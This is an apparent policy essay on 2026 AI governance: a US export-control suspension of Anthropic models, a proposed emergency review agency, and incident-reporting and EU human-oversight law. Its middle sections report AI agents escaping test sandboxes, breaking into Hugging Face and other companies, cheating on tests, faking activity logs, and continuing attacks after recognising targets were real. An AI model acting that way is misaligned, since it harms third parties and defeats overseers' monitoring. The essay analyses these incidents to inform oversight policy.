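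When Mythos 5 came back online, only about 100 vetted US institutions could use it, according to *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (Maldonado, 2026). Anthropic said it was still working with the government to extend access to other partners at home and abroad. But Lutnick's letter of June 30 had ended the license requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. From then on, the limits on Mythos 5 seem to have rested on an understanding between Anthropic and the government, neither of which has published the full terms.

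### What ended the order

Anthropic trained a new safeguard that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless requests. The Commerce Department's AI testing center evaluated both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the center's researchers agreed both were "extraordinarily strong". If they thought that of the old safeguards, the case for a worldwide shutdown looks weaker. However, only Anthropic has reported their opinion, and the center had stopped publishing its findings around this time.

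Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- It will give government testers expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff working alongside them.
- It will quickly notify officials of significant weaknesses and patterns of misuse.
- It will devote teams and computing power to joint research.
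- It will work toward a shared, voluntary standard for the industry.

Some of this continued work that Anthropic was already doing. It is unclear how much of it Lutnick demanded. His June 26 letter mentions a commitment to work on "protocols and standards and releases" but gives no details. Maldonado complains that the settlement produced no published standard for what had triggered the order or what satisfied the government. Another developer in the same position would therefore have to negotiate from scratch.

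### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs a license for a particular kind of export. These letters take effect immediately, without the public comment period that a new regulation usually requires. Commerce had used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security.

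The letter cites two grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A regulation also lets Commerce require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) acknowledges that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for concern about that risk. But the order covered foreign persons of every nationality, so Anthropic needed a license to serve Canadian users as well as Russian ones.

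The order also covered foreigners inside the United States because of the deemed-export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person on American soil as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule exempts lawful permanent residents.

Whether *using* a model amounts to such a release is much less clear. If someone in Paris sends a question to Fable 5 on a server in Virginia, the model sends back an answer, but its weights and code stay on the server. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says that calling this a release of the model is a considerable stretch. In 2016 Commerce explained that merely potential access to a technology does not count as a release. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though an engineer can sometimes recover the source code from it.

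In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, Commerce had also told companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The opinions were still on its website when Lutnick sent his letter. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to remote use. The bill would seem unnecessary if Commerce could already regulate remote use.

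Commerce could reply that a rival can distill a model by asking it an enormous number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic has warned that Chinese labs do this, so it can't easily claim that customers take nothing valuable away. Commerce could also argue that the answers themselves are exports. Export law defines "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, says this arguably covers some of what a model writes, such as help with a cyberattack. But that argument supports controls on particular answers. To justify blocking every foreign user, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop dangerous answers, which the two sides disagreed about.

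The Commerce Department's authority is clearest over the model weights, which ordinary users never access. A control limited to weights would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, perhaps including some of the people needed to fix the problem.

Three days after the order, before the letter was public, Rozenshtein called the legal authority plausible. Lawyers who had read the letter when they wrote have mostly been more doubtful, and their view is better informed. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

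### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, a legal software company with employees in Canada, sued the government on June 23 in federal court in Washington. It had built its platform on Fable 5 and said the shutdown threatened its existence. *Legal Tech Company Wants Access To Anthropic's Top-Line AI Restored* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the company asked the judge to restore its access while the case went on.

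Legion argued that the order exceeded every law that could support it. One of those laws, the president's main statute for economic emergencies, does not permit controls on "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers. Legion also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency makes a decision of great economic or political importance. The doctrine was central to the Supreme Court's February decision to strike down Trump's emergency tariffs.

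Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to its law firm in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The suit therefore did not settle whether using a hosted model is an export. Short emergency orders generally raise this problem, because a shutdown of two or three weeks can seriously damage a small company and still end before a judge decides whether it was legal.

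Commerce has not given up its power to limit the spread of models. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export control bureau, told a House committee in July that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the June 2 process, according to S&P Global (2026). After that remark, a cautious company would probably not treat the review as fully voluntary.

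### Speed, secrecy and the suspicion of retaliation

The government's case for speed is that Fable 5 was already public, so if its safeguards had failed, hackers could keep using it until the government acted. Writing a regulation would have taken months. Kessler said that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that such a letter, unlike a license application, doesn't need sign-off from other departments. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated.

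There was also a good reason to keep the evidence from the public, since publishing it before the flaw was fixed would help attackers. Withholding it from Anthropic made less sense, because Anthropic had to fix the flaw.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* objects that the letter gave no specific details and that officials had presented their evidence only verbally. Amazon had notified the company promptly, and by Friday night Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order. But it still had to guess which finding to rebut and what repair would be enough.

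Anthropic said in its statement that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair statutory process. Two days before the order, Amodei had called for mandatory testing by outsiders.

The two sides also disagreed about how serious the report was. Anthropic said weaker models already on the market could produce the same results. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, described the danger as grave. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had seen the report, thought the government's reaction was "way out of line" with its contents. She was in a position to judge, but Anthropic had chosen her to see the report.

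Many people suspected retaliation, because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over the company's limits on military use. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth added to the suspicion by citing the order as further proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. Only Anthropic received such a letter, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. An administration official told Axios that no other model exceeded the level Mythos had set.

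Sacks denied that the order had any connection with the Pentagon dispute, and the sequence of events gives him some support. The complaint came from one of Anthropic's investors, and other companies also called. The government lifted the order within three weeks, after a technical fix. OpenAI also had to put a model through government reviews that June, and called them unsustainable.

A third explanation is that officials had lost confidence in how Anthropic was granting access. According to Herrera and Nolan, *The Washington Post* reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. The administration had approved a list of 111 organizations for an earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic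 said it quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked.

This history would explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which was never open to the public. It would also mean that Amazon's report was partly an opportunity to take a step that some officials already wanted. Personal hostility is still possible, and several motives may have worked together. The government does not appear to have published any assessment from before it sent the letter, so outsiders can't tell how much the technical evidence mattered. In August, a judge found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. That finding makes the suspicion of hostility more reasonable, but it concerned another department and an earlier decision.

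### Rasser's review agency

Martijn Rasser, a vice president at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, deliberately avoids relying on the retaliation theory in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026). He argues that even sound evidence needs a proper process. He wants Congress to create an agency that can evaluate a claim like Amazon's, and separately to write a narrow emergency power for acting on the result. Without the emergency power, officials would use export law again, and without the agency they could still act on claims that nobody had checked.

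The agency would build on the existing testing center. Normally, it would review frontier models for 30 days before release, with outside validation and written findings. If a credible and acute threat appeared, it could begin a 72-hour emergency review and then issue a temporary order. An independent party would have to validate the finding, and the agency would have to publish or file a written determination within 30 days. If the agency missed a deadline, the order would lapse. The government would bear the burden of proof throughout, and companies could go to court.

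Rasser argues that 72 hours would be enough to test a frontier model, even though developers take months, because the agency would be checking one specific claim against results it already had from the pre-release review. That is reasonable for a known model, but it makes the emergency power depend on the mandatory review, by far the more controversial part of his plan. A weaker version could use test results that companies already share voluntarily.

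Rasser also has to answer the objection that industry would capture such an agency. He argues that June was already a case of capture, since the outcome depended on which chief executive could reach which cabinet secretary. He would give the agency's leaders fixed, staggered terms and a waiting period before industry jobs, pay for the agency from public funds instead of company fees, and require unclassified findings. His claim that the remaining risk would be "strictly less" than under the present system is too strong, because a captured agency can distort every decision for years, while a phone call can distort only one. His safeguards would at least make capture easier to notice.

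Rasser cites proposals of about $84 million and $100 million a year for the testing center. These sums are modest, though roughly eight to ten times its current funding.

### The same report, one step at a time

If the agency had existed on June 11 and Amazon had taken its report there, the agency would first have sent Anthropic the evidence that evening, in writing and in confidence, and asked for a response. Maldonado recommends this kind of private notice by analogy with how researchers disclose software flaws. Both models would have stayed online over the weekend while the agency tried to reproduce the result and ran the same test on other companies' models.

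The 72 hours would end on Sunday evening, June 14, and the next step would depend on the findings. The table applies Rasser's four levels to Fable 5.

| What the review finds | What happens to Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| A narrow weakness that gives attackers little they lack | It stays online while Anthropic repairs the safeguard and monitors for misuse |
| Moderate help for attackers | It stays online under conditions, such as narrower access and more detailed logs |
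| A route past the safeguards to highly dangerous abilities | Only vetted users keep access until a repair passes testing |
| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order suspends it, and a classified review begins |

Much of the disagreement was about whether weaker models could do the same, which testers could have checked over a weekend. If they could, as Anthropic said, the report belongs in the first row and Fable 5 would have stayed online. If Sacks was right, the report belongs in the third row, where the remedy is similar to the restricted access that Lutnick eventually allowed for Mythos 5.

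Someone also has to decide how serious each weakness is. Anthropic has proposed scoring a weakness on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack would take, and how easily others could discover the method. These criteria are sensible, but Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, so an agency that adopted it would need to do its own scoring.

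Maldonado would also require the government to show, before restricting an American model, that the same capability isn't already available in open or foreign ones. Otherwise the restriction would only push users toward models that no US authority can repair or switch off. The comparison is worth making, but it shouldn't decide the matter alone, because a popular hosted model may be far easier for an amateur criminal to use than an obscure downloaded one with the same abilities.

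In a true emergency, 72 hours may also be too long. If attackers were already using Fable 5 against hospitals, the agency would need to suspend it first and finish the review afterward. Rasser's top level seems to allow this, but his description of the emergency process puts the review before the order. A statute would have to settle which comes first. It should also cover American users, because the export order formally left them free to use both models and they could attack hospitals too.

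Time limits alone would not have helped in June, because the order lasted 18 days and Rasser would allow 30 before a written determination. The milder steps would have helped users, and knowing the reasons would have helped Anthropic.

The company has to prepare for those milder steps in advance. Anthropic responded to a restriction on foreigners with a worldwide shutdown because it had no way that evening to separate foreign users from the rest. It would have had similar trouble with an order limiting Fable 5 to vetted users unless it already knew who they were and could cut off everyone else. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require frontier developers to be able to throttle or suspend their models as well as shut them down, according to *AI models are escaping their cages*, from Lieu's office. For a graduated power to work, developers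 would also have to test those intermediate controls before an emergency, as they would an off switch.

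## AI agents that left their test environments in 2026, and the laws on reporting such incidents

Some of the worst failures of control in 2026 happened while developers were still testing their models, whereas Fable 5 was already on the market when the US government intervened in June. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had got into the systems of three other organizations. Neither company had noticed at the time. California officials decided that the state's law on reporting AI safety incidents did not cover the Hugging Face attack.

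### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI had asked the agents to complete ExploitGym, a set of exercises that tests whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran the agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and switched off the usual safeguards against hacking to measure the models' full ability. The agents found a way onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers, and broke in to get them. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test.

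Part of the test may have been unsolvable. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of its 898 exercises have never been completed by any model, and those 198 account for 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on their improvised message board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among the things that need explaining. On this account, the agents were cheating on the test and had no larger plan. That makes their motives less worrying, but what they will do to pass a test is still a concern.

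OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents. Around May 26 an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed some forbidden internet access. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it. On July 5, after the agents' activity had crashed a shared software service, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, and hacking tests resumed on July 7, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

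The staff who handled the June alarm were on the loop, but they did not understand what they saw. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognize the significance of the agents' messages, even after the July crash.

The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from July 11 to July 13. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process its datasets, took credentials and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used four accounts on other companies' services. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data, and Hugging Face found no tampering with the models it offers to the public.

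Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack, through its own AI-assisted monitoring. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, said that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack and that the company had told law enforcement, but the company could not say whose model was responsible. OpenAI didn't know either, and on July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had accessed its data.

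OpenAI discovered its agents' attack on Hugging Face only because the agents were also attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, which set off an alarm on July 19. On July 20, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public on July 21. By then Hugging Face had already called in the FBI, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*.

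### Anthropic's three incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching the records of 141,006 test runs on July 23 and had identified all three of its incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April, so they had gone unnoticed for up to three months. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company notified its testing partner, Irregular, and the three affected organizations on July 27 and published its account on July 30. The account doesn't mention notifying any government body.

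In each case, Anthropic had asked a model to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the prompt, the model was in a simulation without internet access. But Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the setup, and the model did have internet access.

Claude Opus 4.7 caused the most serious harm. The fictional company had the same name as a real website, so in four runs the model attacked the real company, taking credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but continued the attack.

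Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed up for about an hour. The package ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's scanner that checks new packages for malware, and the model used credentials from it to get further into the company's infrastructure. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing such a package on the real internet would be wrong, but it then persuaded itself that the internet it saw was fake.

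The third model, an internal research version, scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic sees this as a hopeful sign about newer models, though it says that three uncontrolled cases can't establish a trend.

None of the three organizations appears to have known about the intrusion, and without the search they might never have found out. Two told Anthropic they had not detected it, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published.

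In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) was more critical of the models, citing motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. It also acknowledged that the company's monitoring had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. Anthropic now asks those partners to run hacking tests without internet access by default, check that each exercise can be solved, and use a monitor that ends any run that goes out of bounds.

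Government testers reported a similar incident on August 4, when Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access for the test. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an agent faked identities to plant malware, and that OpenAI disclosed two more escapes the same day.

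### Earlier warnings and the wider count

Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not monitoring its newest models well enough during testing. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. The newspaper reviewed the emails, so the warning is well documented, but the claim that no extra controls followed rests on the two employees, who spoke anonymously. Their warning matters because it identified the safeguard that later failed.

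Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) dates some complaints about security at OpenAI to before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. These older complaints concerned the company's security practices in general, so they are weaker evidence about the July attack.

On September 16, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and announced a new process for staff to report safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). By the end of the month, its total was above ten. The incidents included attempts to break into US government websites, as well as agents that hid their mistakes, invented data or uploaded files without permission, according to a Chinese-language summary of the Times story (杨, 2026, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*). OpenAI's spokesman replied that the company takes every report seriously and had slowed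 some of its AI development. Google and Meta have also disclosed incidents.

OpenAI has the longest list of incidents, but this does not establish that it has the worst record, because each company decides what to count and how hard to look. A company that searches its old test records will find more incidents than a company that doesn't.

Outsiders have had only a partial view of these incidents. OpenAI invited two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study how its agents behaved. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says they could examine activity from July 7 to July 13, while Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, gives the period as June 26 to July 13. Neither period includes May, when the first signs appeared. The reviewers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards or investigation had worked. In October,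 outside reviewers reported gaps in one company's monitoring of its agents.

### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. New York followed that December with the RAISE Act, which the legislature then amended to bring it closer to California's law. In October, MultiState (2025) had predicted this kind of alignment, which would help both states answer the complaint that AI companies face a patchwork of rules. Illinois has since passed its own law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

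| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations; heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Developers of such models with more than $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
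| Who receives the report | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

McGuireWoods' *California’s First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) sets out the California thresholds. The attorney general enforces the law in both states, and in California only the larger developers can be fined.

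New York's definition of an incident closely follows California's, which covers four kinds of event:

1. Someone gets at a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true. The statute sets the bar at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single event.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
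4. A model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior.

According to a California Assembly analysis, lawmakers changed an earlier draft of SB 53 so that some kinds of incident count only if they cause harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

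### Whether OpenAI owed California a report

OpenAI is a covered developer, so whether it had to report the incident depends on the four definitions. The first three do not apply, because nobody has reported that model weights left the company, the attack fell far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and nobody was hurt when OpenAI lost control of its agents.

The fourth is harder to judge. The agents got around OpenAI's network controls, and METR found that they had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. OpenAI acknowledges that models sometimes tried to tamper with their records to hide cheating, but says they were trying to fool the automated graders and that the logs its monitors read stayed intact. If that is right, the agents attempted deception without subverting the monitoring. Officials would also have to decide whether the episode showed a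 materially higher risk of catastrophe. I think it is at least some evidence of that when a group of agents breaks out of a sandbox and spends three days inside another company's systems.

A developer is not exempt from reporting an incident just because it happened during internal testing. The first three definitions contain no exception for tests, so a death caused by a model under evaluation would be reportable. The exception in the fourth covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer. ExploitGym tested hacking skill, and OpenAI did not intend it to elicit attacks on the company's own controls. Some of the earlier misbehavior, in May, happened in training runs rather than evaluations.

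California read its law more narrowly. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told an Assembly hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold". His office later said that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That describes the statute fairly, but it is an odd response to the first known attack by a group of AI agents acting on their own.

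If a report had been due, the 15-day deadline would have been August 4, counting from July 20, when OpenAI made the connection. New York's 72-hour deadline would have been July 23. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly before either date, so the deadlines matter less here than the laws' definitions.

SB 53 also leaves out some of the organizations involved. It places duties on developers, but Anthropic's incidents happened in a contractor's test environment and the British one in a government's. A federal bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would exempt testing more broadly. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require reports only of events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", although its sponsors cited the Hugging Face attack as a reason to pass it. The bill was drafted several days before the attack was disclosed, which probably explains the mismatch.

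The state has other ways to look into the case, and California's attorney general has announced an investigation. The European Commission has reportedly questioned both companies. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier and stricter bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have required yearly outside audits and a kill switch.

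### How aviation and nuclear power report near misses

Operators in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power must report some incidents even when no one is hurt. American aircraft operators must immediately notify federal accident investigators of certain serious incidents, such as a flight-control failure or a fire in the air. Nuclear plant operators have long had to phone the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within one, four or eight hours, depending on the event, and to send a written report on many events within 60 days. They must also report conditions that could have prevented a safety system from working.

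Aviation has a second reporting channel, for mistakes that regulators would otherwise never hear about. Pilots, controllers and mechanics can report them in confidence to NASA, which removes the names and shares the lessons. Except in cases involving crimes or accidents, the Federal Aviation Administration generally does not use these reports to punish anyone, and it waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days.

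In OpenAI's case, the closest equivalent to a nuclear near miss is the discovery on July 5 that agents had taken over a service meant to help contain them. At the time, no outsider was known to have been harmed. Under a duty to report failed containment within 72 hours, an official would have received a report by July 8, three days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The official might not have acted on it, but someone outside the company would have had a reason to ask why the hacking tests had already resumed.

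The comparison has limits because a reactor has a known list of safety systems, and engineers broadly agree on what it means for one to fail. AI agents, by contrast, misbehave all the time in small ways, and OpenAI reviewed millions of model runs for signs of it. If every attempt to cheat on a test were reportable, the Office of Emergency Services would receive more reports than it could handle. A workable rule would need a narrower trigger, such as an agent reaching a system outside its test or taking control of the software that confines it. All of the incidents OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July would meet that standard.

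Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends the present scope of SB 53 because the law addresses demonstrated risks rather than hypothetical harms. It also says the reporting rules should give lawmakers the information they need to improve the law. Those two aims conflicted in July, when the risk had been demonstrated but the reporting rules produced no information about it.

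### Whether mandatory reports discourage candor

The argument against a broader reporting duty is that companies learn most from a failure when nobody is trying to assign blame. Engineers call a review done this way a blameless postmortem, and Anthropic used the term for its own review. That review was quick, specific and embarrassing to the company, and no law required it. The prospect of a fine might have led Anthropic to consult lawyers first. It might also have discouraged the company from searching its old test runs at all, because a reporting deadline that starts at discovery gives a company some reason not to look for incidents.

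This is a serious objection, and Anthropic's conduct is good evidence for it, but OpenAI's is weaker evidence. By the time OpenAI spoke, Hugging Face had published its own account, called in the FBI and found traces that pointed back to OpenAI. Lawyers were also involved from the start, since OpenAI's outside experts were working for its counsel. Voluntary disclosure was also incomplete. According to Mission Local, Reuters linked OpenAI in September to a May incident that the company had not made public, in which agents hijacked a German website.

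Aviation suggests that mandatory reporting and candor are partly compatible. European law requires airlines and their staff to report a long list of safety events, normally within 72 hours. It largely protects people who report honest mistakes, but punishes failure to report, recklessness and deliberate wrongdoing.

SB 53 keeps incident reports out of public records and protects some whistleblowers, though lawmakers removed contractors from that protection. But it also lets the state fine a large developer for breaking its own published safety framework, so an honest incident report could supply the evidence for a fine. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has already accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

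California could fix this by barring the attorney general from using a prompt and truthful report as evidence against the company that filed it, but the state could still build a case from other sources. It could also require developers to search their test records for incidents at regular intervals, so that they would no longer benefit from not looking. The outside auditors that six companies accepted in the White House accord that September might check whether the searches had been done.

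OpenAI seems less worried about candor than the objection implies. In August it asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A company in the middle of a scandal has obvious reasons to make such a request, so lawmakers should judge the request by the amendments OpenAI is willing to support. One test would be whether OpenAI accepts a duty to report what its staff found on July 5.

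## The European Union's AI Act: human oversight required by law

California decided that its AI law did not cover the Hugging Face attack. The European Union is still working out whether its much broader AI Act of 2024 does. The Act pursues human control in two ways. Companies that sell or use AI for sensitive decisions, such as who gets a job or a loan, must give trained people the means to override the system and stop it. Companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce the models' risks, including the risk that people lose control of them. In December 2026, only the rules for general-purpose models were in force.

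### What Article 14 asks for

The Act calls a system high-risk because of what people use it for. The examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or rates borrowers, as well as robot-assisted surgery and safety components in transport. Under Article 14 the provider, which is the company that develops such a system or sells it under its own name, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, those people must be able to:

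- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The words "in a safe state" add the safe fallback that was missing from the off switch Kennedy proposed to the White House. But the whole list applies only "as appropriate and proportionate". The Act does not generally require a person to approve each decision, so a bank could often comply with a person on or over the loop.

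The rule is stricter for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. However, EU or national law can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum, which are probably the settings where a false match does the most harm.

The Act's other duties fall on the deployer, the organization that uses the system. A bank that buys credit-scoring software must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. It must keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell applicants that AI helps decide their case. If the bank has reason to think the software endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using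 it and inform the supplier and the national authority. In effect, deployers must suspend such a system without waiting for an official's order, which allows a quick response if they notice the problem.

The division of labor is especially awkward for automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act makes providers responsible for enabling awareness of the bias. Much of the cause, however, lies in the workplace. A loan officer who has 90 seconds per file and must justify every override in writing will mostly agree with the software, however well its maker has explained the danger. Laux and Ruschemeier also doubt that awareness is enough, and want the technical standards that will add detail to the Act to draw on research into how people work with AI.

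Manheim and Homewood complain more broadly that the Act assumes oversight works, without giving evidence or clearly defining what oversight requires. They fault the Code of Practice for not supplying the definition they expected. This is slightly unfair, because the code covers general-purpose models and was never meant to explain Article 14. But they are right that standards bodies now have to define effective oversight after legislators have already relied on it.

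### The 2026 amendments

Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026. In 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments, saying its consultations had found problems that could jeopardize the start of key provisions. Parliament adopted the agreed text on June 16, 2026, and it entered into force on July 27, days before the old deadline. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates for high-risk systems.

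| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring, education, credit and biometrics | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's powers to enforce those duties | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |

A system already on the market before its compliance date is generally exempt from the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly, so some older software will stay outside Article 14 even longer. Because of the delay, nobody yet knows from experience whether Article 14 works. The available evidence comes from experiments on human reviewers.

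### Do human reviewers catch errors?

Psychologists described automation bias in aviation long before modern AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts flight experiments in which people followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked their instruments less when the automation was present.

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, used this kind of finding to criticize oversight requirements in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveyed 41 such policies. He argues that most people cannot do what the policies ask. They do not reliably tell good advice from bad, deferring to some bad advice and overriding some good advice. Green concludes that the policies do harm, because they let an agency justify adopting a faulty algorithm by pointing to a safeguard that doesn't work,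 and then leave the person using the algorithm to take the blame. He would make agencies show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that tests support the proposed form of oversight. The public would then review that case.

A large experiment by the Commission's own researchers supports him. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. Some received advice from a system that discriminated and others from a system programmed to be fair, and they were equally likely to follow either one. The fair system reduced gender bias in the outcome, so the choice of system mattered more than the presence of a human check. The European Commission (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

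One reason may be that discrimination rarely shows in a single case. A loan officer who sees one rejected woman cannot tell whether the software rejects women more often than similar men. Somebody has to compare hundreds of decisions to find out, which is a job for a person over the loop.

Another study, *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), had 528 people screen résumés with simulated AI advice. Without AI, or with an unbiased system, they chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the advice favored one group, they favored that group too, in up to 90% of cases. *The Overreliance Trap*, a summary of the study by the consultancy OwnYourAI, calls this an almost perfect copy of the AI's bias. The recommendations swayed even some participants who thought poorly of them, which is a problem for the AI Act because it relies on awareness.

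The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
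|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience more than doubled the success rate against bad advice, but even the best group got most of those cases wrong. The experiment's 30% error rate is unrealistically high, since a real product that erred that often would soon lose its users' trust. It isn't obvious whether reviewers would catch a larger or smaller share of errors at a more realistic rate, because a reviewer who meets one error in a thousand cases has even less reason to stay alert.

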